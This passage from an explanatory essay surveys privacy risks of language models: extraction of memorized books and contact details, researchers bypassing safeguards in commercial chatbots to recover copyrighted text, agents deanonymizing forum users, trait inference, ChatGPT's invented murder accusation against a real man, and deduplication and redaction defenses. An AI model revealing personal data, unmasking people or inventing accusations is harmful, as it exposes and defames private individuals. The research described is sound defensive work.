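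They first had to remove quotations from the newer books. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly trained on. Without such quotations, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

By this standard, Llama 3.1 had memorized 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage passed the threshold.

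Much of this text would never appear in practice. Someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* falls from 68.5% to 12.3%, or to 18.7% if small differences are allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text extractable only if it clears the threshold and someone could produce it with a realistic number of attempts.

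This distinction is mostly reassuring for a person described in a memorized text, but an attacker does not always have to sample from the model. Someone who can read the model's probabilities and has a short list of possible addresses could check which one the model gives the highest probability, as researchers do when they measure a canary's exposure.

### Partial memorization

A model may also have memorized most of a text but get a few tokens wrong. Chen and Shokri measure this in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* by counting the tokens in a continuation that are not the model's top prediction when it is given the correct preceding tokens.

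Suppose an identity number has nine digits, each stored as one token, and the model ranks the correct digit first in seven positions. Greedy decoding goes wrong at the first of the other two, so the standard test doesn't detect the number. But there are only 36 ways to choose the two positions and nine alternative digits for each, so an attacker would have to check 36 × 9² = 2,916 numbers instead of a billion.

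Chen and Shokri's attack narrows the search by choosing tokens to which the target model assigns an unusually high probability compared with a reference model, such as a smaller model from the same family. It recovered some 10-token continuations that contained one or two errors of this kind.

They also report that partial memorization accounts for around 90% of training sequences. This figure is hard to interpret because Cooper and colleagues found many false positives at ten tokens, and a model can rank most words in an ordinary sentence as the most likely next word without having seen the sentence. The identity number is a better example of the danger than this figure, because general knowledge of language would not help a model predict seven of its digits.

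### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

The first practical demonstration on a released model came in 2021, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they examined 1,800 candidate texts and confirmed more than 600 as verbatim training data, including personal contact details. Stout's rate of 0.1% is based on these extractions. The rate among the examined texts was about one in three, but the researchers had selected those texts because they looked memorized, and neither rate measures the risk to any particular person.

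The methods that had worked on GPT-2 worked less well on chatbots. In November 2023, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published an attack that made ChatGPT output training data at 150 times its normal rate. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers checked the outputs against a large collection of text that probably resembled it. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), they counted an output only if at least 50 tokens exactly matched text in that collection. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

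The prompts in that attack were unrelated to the text the model produced. An attacker could therefore collect other people's data in bulk but could not easily use the method to look up a chosen person.

### Books from open and commercial models

Later work on books was much more targeted. In 2025, Cooper and another group of colleagues reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They supplied only a short piece of the original text at the start. Llama 3.1 is an open model, so they could control how it selected each token, and no company's filters could block the output.

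In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the same was possible with four commercial models, which do have such filters. They used 13 books, 11 of which were still in copyright in the United States. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and tried to obtain the rest. To rule out coincidences, they counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book.

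The table below gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers the requests for further text after the opening.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

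To begin extracting text, the researchers had to bypass safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. Each figure comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model, so the table does not rank the models by risk.

The amount of *Harry Potter* recovered was unusual. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. A small percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced came to about 3,700 words.

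As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models continued even its opening closely enough to reach the next stage, as expected if the other results come from memorization. But one control book is not enough to set a threshold, and all four models failed in the same way on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel included in Books3. The length of the matches is stronger evidence, because good guessing could not plausibly produce thousands of nearly correct words in a row.

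These percentages may not apply to models the developers have released since. But the study shows that commercial models in wide use in 2025 held long texts that their developers did not want them to reproduce.

### Personal details

Popular books are close to a worst case for memorization because the web contains so many copies and quotations of them. The commercial test also used mostly books that Llama 3.1 was known to have memorized well. A private person's details might appear on only two or three pages, so in this respect they probably resemble *The Duchess War* more than *Harry Potter*.

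These studies offer much less evidence about personal details. The attack on GPT-2 recovered real contact details, which shows that this can happen, but GPT-2 is now seven years old. Rijo also reports that a draft expert report for the Council of Europe cites a study in which extracting email signatures cost around $200. Signatures often contain a name, an employer and a phone number. It is hard to say how worrying this result is without knowing how many signatures were extracted for that amount, or how many belonged to private individuals.

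The Enron test used real employees' emails, and the matched emails suggest that most of what it recovered was memorized. But Hayes and colleagues did not separate confidential messages from standard legal notices, and a 50-token passage could be either. They also tested whether the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model would produce phone numbers that appear more than once in its training data when given the text before each number. Numbers that appeared more often were easier to extract. This test was meant to measure the effect of repetition, and the researchers write that they considered personal information "only cursorily" and left extraction rates for its different types to future work.

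For books, the studies described here measure how much of a whole work a model has memorized, set thresholds based on newer books by the same author, and report the cost of extraction from four commercial models. None of them measures anything comparable for people, such as the share of private individuals whose phone number a commercial model would give to a user who asked for it and named the person. The best available figures on how exposure grows with the number of copies in the training data come from the invented biographies in Hubble.

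A matched comparison for phone numbers should be fairly easy to design, even though the numbers are short. A model that had never seen a particular ten-digit number would give it a probability of about one in ten billion. If a model gives the correct number a probability of one in a thousand, which is ten million times higher, general knowledge would not explain the difference. Area codes make some digits predictable, but numbers from the same area could serve as controls.

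Memorization is harder to establish for email addresses. Many employers use the same format for everyone, so a model might produce the correct address from a person's name and employer without having memorized it. Researchers could measure how often this happens by testing the model on people who joined the same employers after its training data ends.

### Where the figure of 0.00012% comes from

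The lack of direct evidence about people makes it tempting to rely on overall rates. The most striking of these comes from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the company filed on September 4 in a federal court in New York. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing it there for copyright infringement. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim matches:

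$$\frac{24}{20{,}000{,}000} = 0.0000012 = 0.00012\%$$

The publishers' experts found rates of the same order or lower, from 0.000002% to 0.00011%, and the longest matches were 29 and 43 words. OpenAI also says that at most 0.00007% of conversations reproduced text from the books at issue in a related case (MLex, *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims*, 2026). The company repeated the figure of 24 matches in another brief on October 23 (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). As of mid-November, the judge had not decided whether training on the articles was lawful, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

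The figure is a share of conversations, not articles, and most of those conversations presumably had nothing to do with old news articles. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers claim rights in more than 10.8 million works, of which their experts believe OpenAI used 6.3 million in training. The 24 matches do not show how many of those works the models have memorized, and the expert wasn't looking for personal details.

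The rate also depends on OpenAI's safeguards. The company trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted articles and has added a filter to block copied text. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million logs that predate the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A filter can protect people who use ChatGPT or appear in its output, but it does not remove anything from the model's weights.

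The number of matches depends heavily on how a match is defined. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Microsoft, also a defendant, examined 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot. It found that 59,545 of them (0.73%) shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content. Under a stricter definition, Microsoft counted only 24 responses. The looser count is about 2,500 times higher, although it may include common phrases and quotations that Copilot had just found on the web.

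The publishers dispute whether OpenAI's sample is representative. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations it should have kept. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because of continuing deletions and another 731,402 because of a processing error. According to the motion, the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. Even if these allegations are correct, they matter more for the copyright case than for memorization, because text that ChatGPT fetches from a website during a conversation does not come from its weights.

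### What a low average leaves out

The 24 matches are reasonable evidence that people using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes rarely receive verbatim passages from these articles. They don't measure how likely the model is to reveal an individual's details to someone who asks for them, which is what that individual needs to know.

Let q be the share of conversations in which someone asks for a particular woman's phone number, and p the probability that the model then gives the correct number. The rate in the logs is q × p. If one conversation in 20 million asks for the number and the model gives it correctly half the time, the rate is

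$$\frac{1}{20{,}000{,}000} \times 0.5 = 0.0000025\%$$

That is 1/48 of OpenAI's figure, yet anyone who asks for her number has a 50% chance of getting it. A sample of 20 million conversations would contain about one such request, which is far too few to distinguish this model from one that never reveals the number. For most private individuals, the sample would contain no requests.

The rate would also barely change if someone started looking for her. If p is only 1%, the formula for repeated attempts gives an attacker a 95% chance of seeing the correct number at least once in 299 requests. Those requests would be a tiny fraction of all conversations. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation, even a rate of 0.00012% would mean about 1,200 matches every week.

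Tests that target particular works avoid the problem of irrelevant conversations. OpenAI reports that its expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly selected works and found no copied text in more than 68,000 outputs. This is better evidence than the logs, but it does not rule out a small group of exposed works. When a random sample contains no cases, the standard upper 95% limit on the true share is three divided by the sample size. For 710 works that is about 0.4%, so more than 45,000 of the 10.8 million works could still be exposed.

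More determined attacks did extract copied text. OpenAI's expert targeted 19 articles with more than 9,400 prompts designed to force copying, and recovered 2.3% of their content on average. Experts for three groups of publishers used over 250 million prompts, some on models that OpenAI had not released to the public. They recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those. OpenAI presents these results as proof that its models reproduce little. In a newspaper article, 4.4% may be only a sentence or two, but a single sentence from a page about a private person could include a home address.

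## Inferences about people whose text was not memorized

A language model can reveal personal information about someone even if its weights hold none of that person's text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pseudonymous commenter who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly inferred from that remark that the commenter was in Melbourne, where hook turns are common. It could do this because it had learned about hook turns from many other people's writing.

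Researchers call this attribute inference. A stranger now knows where the commenter lives, even though training the model disclosed nothing about the commenter by the leave-one-out test. By the same test, the census disclosed nothing about a Lincoln County resident whose race anyone could guess.

### Guessing traits from posts, chats and advertisements

Staab and colleagues gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer up to eight traits of each writer. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. It got location right 86.2% of the time, age 78.3% and income 62.5%. The researchers also looked for memorized text in the comments and found only a few common web addresses and quotations.

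An answer counted as correct if it matched the researchers' own judgment from reading the profiles, and they included only traits they were reasonably certain about. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 could nearly match careful human readers where there were clues to find, not that it could profile 85% of Reddit users. Its main advantages were cost and speed, since the models needed about 100 times less money and 240 times less time than people did. Deleting explicit clues helped only partly. After a commercial tool removed places, names, ages and dates from the comments, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time.

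More recent studies compare a model's guesses with what people say about themselves. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated traits such as their age or gender, then asked Meta's Llama 3.3 to guess those traits from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong guesses and missed cases. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, while giving everyone the most common answer scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

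The score for country is less impressive than it looks because messages in Portuguese pointed to Brazil, and some mentions of places may have survived the filter, which targeted statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity. The model also mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, recognized only 53% of the Pakistanis, and put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. In its explanations, it often cited technical skill as evidence that a user was male or Western.

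Language models can infer personal traits without seeing anything a person wrote. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) used only the advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash guessed gender correctly for 76% of them and preferred political party for 42%, compared with 50% and 20% for random guesses based on national figures. It did no better than those guesses on income bracket. The comparison overstates what the ads contributed, because the volunteers were not typical Australians. Always guessing the gender that is more common nationally was right for only 36% of them, so always guessing the other would have been right for 64%. Compared with that 64%, the ads improved accuracy by about 13 percentage points, not 26.

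Inferences about health are more worrying, but the evidence on them is thinner. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 traits, some of them clinical, from a single conversation.

### Matching accounts to named people

In the census attack, the researchers attached names to reconstructed records by matching block, sex and age with an outside list. An agent, a language model that can carry out steps such as web searches by itself, can do much the same with text. It infers facts about the writer, such as a profession, a town and a former employer, then searches the public web, which serves as the outside list, for a named person who fits them all. A match attaches a name to everything the writer's account has posted.

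*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM agent could identify people from their posts, using 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each user's posts. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

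They also tried the reverse, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000. As a baseline, they adapted a 2008 attack in which Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used a few film ratings to identify people's records in a dataset Netflix published without names. With the systems set so that 99% of claimed matches were correct, the language models found 45.1% of the accounts and the baseline found 0.1%.

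These users had publicly connected their accounts to their names, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous. Less revealing text gave much weaker results. When Lermen and colleagues tried to link Reddit users across different forums using only their opinions about films, they matched 2.8% at the same 99% precision. At 90% precision, the match rate rose from 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

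An attacker working on a real forum would also meet many accounts that match nobody on the list. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their attack could find at least 9% of the matches with 90% precision. This estimate is shaky because their test was too small to confirm such a low error rate. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match and the attack would find nine, so 90% precision would allow it to wrongly name only one of the other 999,900. The researchers tested it on about 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if it made no mistakes on those, its true rate of false matches could be as high as 0.06%, which would mean about 600 wrong names alongside the nine right ones.

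In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to the Netflix ratings. They gave an agent two slightly altered ratings from one person and asked it to find that person's record among 1,000. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 56% to 60% for the 2008 method, which was designed specifically for this kind of data. Ko and colleagues also chose 40 search histories with distinctive details from a set that AOL released in 2006. An agent named 10 of the people, and the researchers confirmed the names from public evidence. Naming a person also links them to any searches in their history about illness, debt or divorce.

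*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) has the largest gap between results on test data and real data. Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had posted about themselves on Reddit, and the five best setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. In 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed, they found only 43 likely matches (3.4%), which they could not confirm. Part of the gap may exist because they used a smaller model for the real interviews and because the artificial ones described people who had put a lot about themselves online.

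Wen and Li then turned off web search, and three models still named the right person in 15% to 28% of the artificial interviews. General patterns might suggest that a speaker is a travel writer in Canada, but they cannot supply the writer's name. This part of the attack therefore relies on information about particular people that the models must have learned during training and stored in their weights, even though nobody extracted a passage of text.

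Mistakes can hurt people unconnected to the account. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

### Whether an inference can violate privacy

Many of the researchers who developed differential privacy say that learning about a population does not violate anyone's privacy, even if the knowledge later applies to a particular person. *Differential Privacy for Statistics* (Dwork and Smith, 2009) describes the goal of a statistical database as learning and publishing facts about the underlying population. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), which Dwork also signed, defends this view against the study by Kenny and colleagues.

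Kenny and colleagues used census data to predict the race of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with the noise the Census Bureau adds as without it, so Kenny and colleagues concluded that the noise might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues reply that the noise should work this way, hiding individual answers while preserving the relationship between names, places and ethnicity. A prediction based on that relationship changes when the voter moves to another neighbourhood.

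They compare it to the discovery that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who knows about the link can conclude that Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker, has a raised risk of cancer. Researchers established the link before Mr. S was born, so their work cannot have violated his privacy. They write that calling it a violation would be "to define science to be a privacy attack".

Zaman and Garimella warn that advertising systems could use traits inferred about people like Mr. S to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing. They cite the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, who argue that data protection law gives people rights over the data that others collect from them but very little protection against what others infer about them. Zaman and Garimella also object to harm to whole groups. An advertiser relying on the guesses in their study would have shown many women, Nigerians, Pakistanis and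 older people offers meant for somebody else.

Suppose Mr. S mentions his cigarette breaks on a forum, and an insurer uses a model to infer from the post that he smokes, then raises his premium. The model learned about smoking and cancer from other people's data and would have learned it without his. Bun and colleagues are right on this point, and a rule against such learning would end medical research.

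But their example starts with us already knowing that Mr. S smokes, whereas here the model inferred it from his own words. The result of the leave-one-out test therefore depends on which data we apply it to. Removing everything about Mr. S from the training data doesn't change the model's conclusion, but removing his post from the data the insurer collected eliminates it. The developer has disclosed nothing about him, but the insurer has learned something from his data that he may never have meant to tell it.

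The higher premium raises a different problem. If 15 of every 100 smokers like Mr. S eventually develop lung cancer, an insurer that charges all 100 more for that risk also charges the 85 who never will. Whether that is fair does not depend on whose records the researchers studied. Harm to a group comes from a pattern in thousands of records, so Mr. S could not have protected himself by refusing to take part in the research. The link between smoking and cancer would have been almost the same without his record.

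A doctor could use the same inference to offer Mr. S a lung scan. This supports Bun and colleagues, because it suggests that rules about insurance would help him more than limits on what models may learn. But this argument does not hold for every inference. If a model infers from someone's posts that they are pregnant or gay and reveals this to their family, the harm occurs before anyone makes a decision.

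### False statements about real people

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but Euronews (2025) reports that the answer correctly gave the number and gender of his children and his home town. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's accuracy principle, according to Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that OpenAI replied that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT.

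The correct details might have come from memorized text or from lucky guesses. A random guess at the sexes of three children is right about one time in eight, and Trondheim, the home town in the story, is one of Norway's largest cities. Asking the same model about comparable Norwegians who are absent from its training data could help settle this. No record of the murders existed to leak, and they are the part of the story that could ruin Holmen's reputation.

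### Which harms the leave-one-out test counts

The table below applies the test to the model's training data, removing everything about the person and not just one document.

| Harm | If the model had trained without anything about the person |
|---|---|
| Guessing a trait from a post or chat | The guess would be the same |
| Naming an account's owner through web search | The search could still find the owner |
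| Naming an account's owner from the weights alone | The model would not know the name |
| A decision based on a pattern across many people | The pattern and the decision would be the same |
| An invented accusation | The model might still invent one |

Under this test, training discloses something about a person only if they can be named from the weights alone. The test excludes the other harms by design. Differential privacy rests on the same comparison, so it excludes them too. Stronger protection during training would therefore not have helped the commenter in Melbourne, and it would not stop an insurer from raising Mr. S's premium.

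## Removing duplicates and personal details before training

Developers can lower the risk of disclosure before training starts by removing repeated passages, which models memorize most readily, and by deleting names, phone numbers and addresses. Some companies also filter a finished model's output to block copied text.

### Finding repeated text

Comparing every passage in a web-sized collection with every other would take far too long. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes two faster methods that developers still use.

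The first method finds exact copies. The software joins all the documents into one long string and sorts its suffixes (the stretches of text from each position to the end) into a list called a suffix array. For "banana", the list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Repeated strings end up at the start of neighbouring entries, as "ana" does in the second and third, so the software only has to compare neighbours. When two documents share at least 50 tokens in a row, it deletes the passage from one of them.

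Exact matching can miss pages that differ by a word every few lines. For those, a method called MinHash estimates how much two documents overlap. It treats each document as a set of short word sequences, A or B, and estimates their Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

"Maria Lopez lives at 12 Elm Street" and "Maria Lopez lives at 40 Elm Street" each contain six two-word sequences. Together they contain eight different sequences, four of which appear in both, so J is 4/8, or 0.5. One changed word lowers J much less on a long page. With the five-word sequences that Lee and colleagues used, changing a word in the middle of a 500-word page leaves J at 0.98.

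To avoid comparing full sets, the software turns the sequences into random-looking numbers and keeps a small sample of them as the document's signature. With Lee and colleagues' settings, the probability of flagging a pair of documents was

$$1-(1-J^{20})^{450}$$

The chance that the software flags a pair of documents is over 99% when their Jaccard similarity, J, is 0.8, about 30% at 0.7 and 0.04% at 0.5. The software then compares each flagged pair in more detail before deleting anything.

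### How much less the models copied

Lee and colleagues tried both methods on C4, a collection of 360 million web documents in which one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original collection and on each cleaned version, then had every model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. For the model trained for one pass on the original data, 1.93% of the generated tokens belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens. Removing near-duplicate documents reduced this to 0.19%, and removing exact repeated passages reduced it to 0.14%.

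Models trained on the deduplicated data predicted new text about as well as the original model, and sometimes better. Lee and colleagues did not look for other drawbacks, but they note that sources and credits often repeat across documents, so deduplication might delete an attribution but keep the text it belongs to.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. They also generated a million texts from each of two of Lee and colleagues' models. The one trained on deduplicated data reproduced about one-twentieth as much training text as the other.

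This is strong evidence that deduplication reduces the copying of long passages. We can learn little from it about phone numbers, because the exact method ignores repeats shorter than 50 tokens and Kandpal and colleagues counted only copies of 400 characters or more in that comparison. Text with only one copy in the training data was not entirely safe either. When a model did output such text, the best membership test recognized 10% of it, compared with 0.1% for guessing, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of newly composed text.

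Developers now deduplicate far larger collections. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes removing about 17% of documents as exact duplicates, which left 40.2 billion. The developers then searched for near-duplicates across the whole collection, including 99 snapshots of the web. According to the report, the main benefit is control over which text to repeat during training. Developers can therefore reintroduce repetition after deduplication. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled copying, regardless of how many duplicates a passage had.

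Most developers remove duplicate documents, according to *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), but those who also remove repeated passages commonly split the collection into parts and search each part separately. If a passage had 1,000 copies spread evenly over 100 parts, this method could leave one copy in each part, or 100 in total.

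### Near-copies

Text can also survive deduplication when its copies differ slightly. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, planted 100-token passages in books and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. Membership inference had an AUC of 0.90 for passages with ten exact copies and 0.59 for passages with only one. When the researchers changed four tokens in every copy but one, the AUC was still 0.87. Four evenly spaced changes were generally enough to keep the copies from sharing 50 tokens in a row, so exact deduplication would have missed them.

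In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, the same researchers (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) later measured how much a near-copy adds to memorization, as a fraction of what an exact copy adds. Across four small open models, the fraction was 0.60 to 0.65 when 10 of a copy's 100 tokens differed, and 0.13 to 0.19 when half differed. Paraphrases written by other language models scored between 0.13 and 0.34, with higher scores for those that shared more wording with the original. The models therefore seemed to memorize wording much more than meaning.

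That may not hold for larger models. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that training on two texts changes a small model's weights in similar ways when the texts share words. For more capable models, shared meaning matters more, even when one text is a translation of the other. They did not test whether anyone could extract a fact about a person. But Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model also revealed details from reworded biographies, so rewording may protect people less as models improve.

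Near-copies are common even in data that developers have already cleaned. The makers of SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens, removed about half of the original text as duplicate documents. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 passages that still had about 1,000 exact copies each and estimated, from a scan of 5% of the collection, that each also had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 token edits. Deleting every shared run of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 near-copies of each passage within 20 edits. If each near-copy counts for 0.3 of an exact copy and the effects simply add up, they are equivalent to about 750 exact copies.

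These passages were unusually repetitive, and some were templated text, such as Wikipedia articles about French towns. The result shows that standard deduplication leaves many near-copies, but not how many near-copies there are of a typical private person's details.

### Details that appear once or on unrelated pages

Deduplication reduces many copies to one, but the leave-one-out test measures the effect of removing that last copy too. One copy in a web-sized collection is usually too little for extraction, but it can be enough in fine-tuning. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on text containing real email addresses that each appeared exactly once. They then extracted some of the addresses by prompting the model with random snippets of web text.

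Some addresses became extractable only after the model later trained on similar ones. The researchers found 177 such cases, removed the later text that contained matching names, and retrained the model. Only 10 of the addresses were still extractable. A person's exposure can therefore depend on other people's data as well as their own.

Suppose a woman's name and phone number appear on 50 unrelated pages, including a club's contact list, a school newsletter and a court filing. The shared line might be ten words long, far short of 50 tokens. Two 500-word pages that have only this line in common contain 986 different five-word sequences and share six, so their Jaccard index is about 0.006. Neither method would remove the copies, so the model would train on her number 50 times. A much shorter matching length would remove the line but would also delete ordinary phrases from a vast number of documents.

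Statistical agencies suppress small cells, the table entries that cover only a few people. An attacker can sometimes recover a suppressed figure by subtraction, so suppression, like deduplication, lowers the risk without setting a limit on what they can learn about a person. Unlike suppression, which withholds figures about unusual people, deduplication removes repeated text and leaves unusual text intact, so it does not protect someone whose details appear on one distinctive page.

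### Removing names, numbers and addresses

Deleting personal details is closer to what agencies do when they suppress a cell. The simplest detectors match patterns, such as groups of three, three and four digits for a US phone number. Others use a trained model to recognize names and places from the surrounding words. Subramani, Ghate and Diab write in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) that such models are too slow for the collections used in initial training, so developers who filter those collections at all tend to rely on patterns.

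Pattern rules work poorly for names. In a small test on résumés, *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) found that they missed every name they had not been given in advance, while three tools with name recognition found everything. Personal details are harder to find in less tidy text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) counted 159 names that Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool, missed in tutoring transcripts. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), Presidio found every email address but no more than 62% of locations.

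Detectors also delete things they should keep. Subramani and colleagues ran an improved set of patterns on the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia. The patterns flagged 1.28 million strings as US phone numbers without a country code, but the researchers estimate that only about 278,000 were real. One false match was 2147483647, the largest number that many programs can store, which starts with a Dallas area code. The researchers did not measure how many real numbers the patterns missed, because people would have had to read through the documents.

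They did show that a model can reproduce personal details left in the data. Given up to 80 tokens of the preceding text, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced about 20% of the hand-checked email addresses and 4% of the phone numbers. The model may have guessed some of the email addresses, but probably not complete phone numbers.

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open model that labels each token using the text on both sides of it, in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). On one large benchmark, it found 98% of the tokens in personal details. It did much worse on short artificial examples, especially when they had no words such as "my home phone number" to identify the detail. The table gives the share of details it found.

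| Type of detail | Clue before the detail | Clue after the detail | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Person's name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Street address or location | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight types | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

When the clue came before the personal detail, OpenAI's filter found 96% of details in English but only about 72% in Turkish and Indonesian. On a set of legal and medical questions, it found 80%, which rose to 96% after OpenAI fine-tuned it on a tenth of the training examples for that set. OpenAI warns users not to treat the filter as a guarantee of anonymity.

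Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains 12.6 million email addresses, so a detector that caught 98% of them would still leave about 250,000. Some people's details will also be missed more often than others'. OpenAI says the filter may overlook uncommon names and regional naming conventions, and a tool that fails to recognize a name on one page will probably miss it on other pages too.

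Even if a tool removed every identifier, the remaining text could still reveal information about a person. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) used a commercial Microsoft tool to remove personal details from patient descriptions in medical exam questions. They then simulated an attacker who knew three facts about a patient, such as a hobby or a recent job loss, and looked for the description that fitted best. The attacker could infer 74% of the original information. Much of this is unsurprising, because the tool is meant to remove identifiers, not symptoms. The figure is also not a leak rate for language models, because the attacker had the cleaned text itself, which someone questioning a trained model would not have.

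*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that better detectors cannot fully solve this problem, because whether a sentence is private depends on context that the text may not contain. Removing everything that might be private could leave almost no text to train on. The paper concludes that removing known details lowers the risk by an unknown amount. When Borkar and colleagues removed some people's details and retrained, the new model memorized details of other people. Granting one person's request for removal can therefore increase someone else's exposure.

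### Blocking copied output

An output filter acts while the model is generating text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built one that checks every token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete a ten-token sequence on a list drawn from the training data, the filter replaces it with another. For the Pile, the list takes up 1.6 gigabytes if it covers only repeated sequences and 40.5 gigabytes if it covers every sequence. The researchers found no loss in the model's performance on other tasks.

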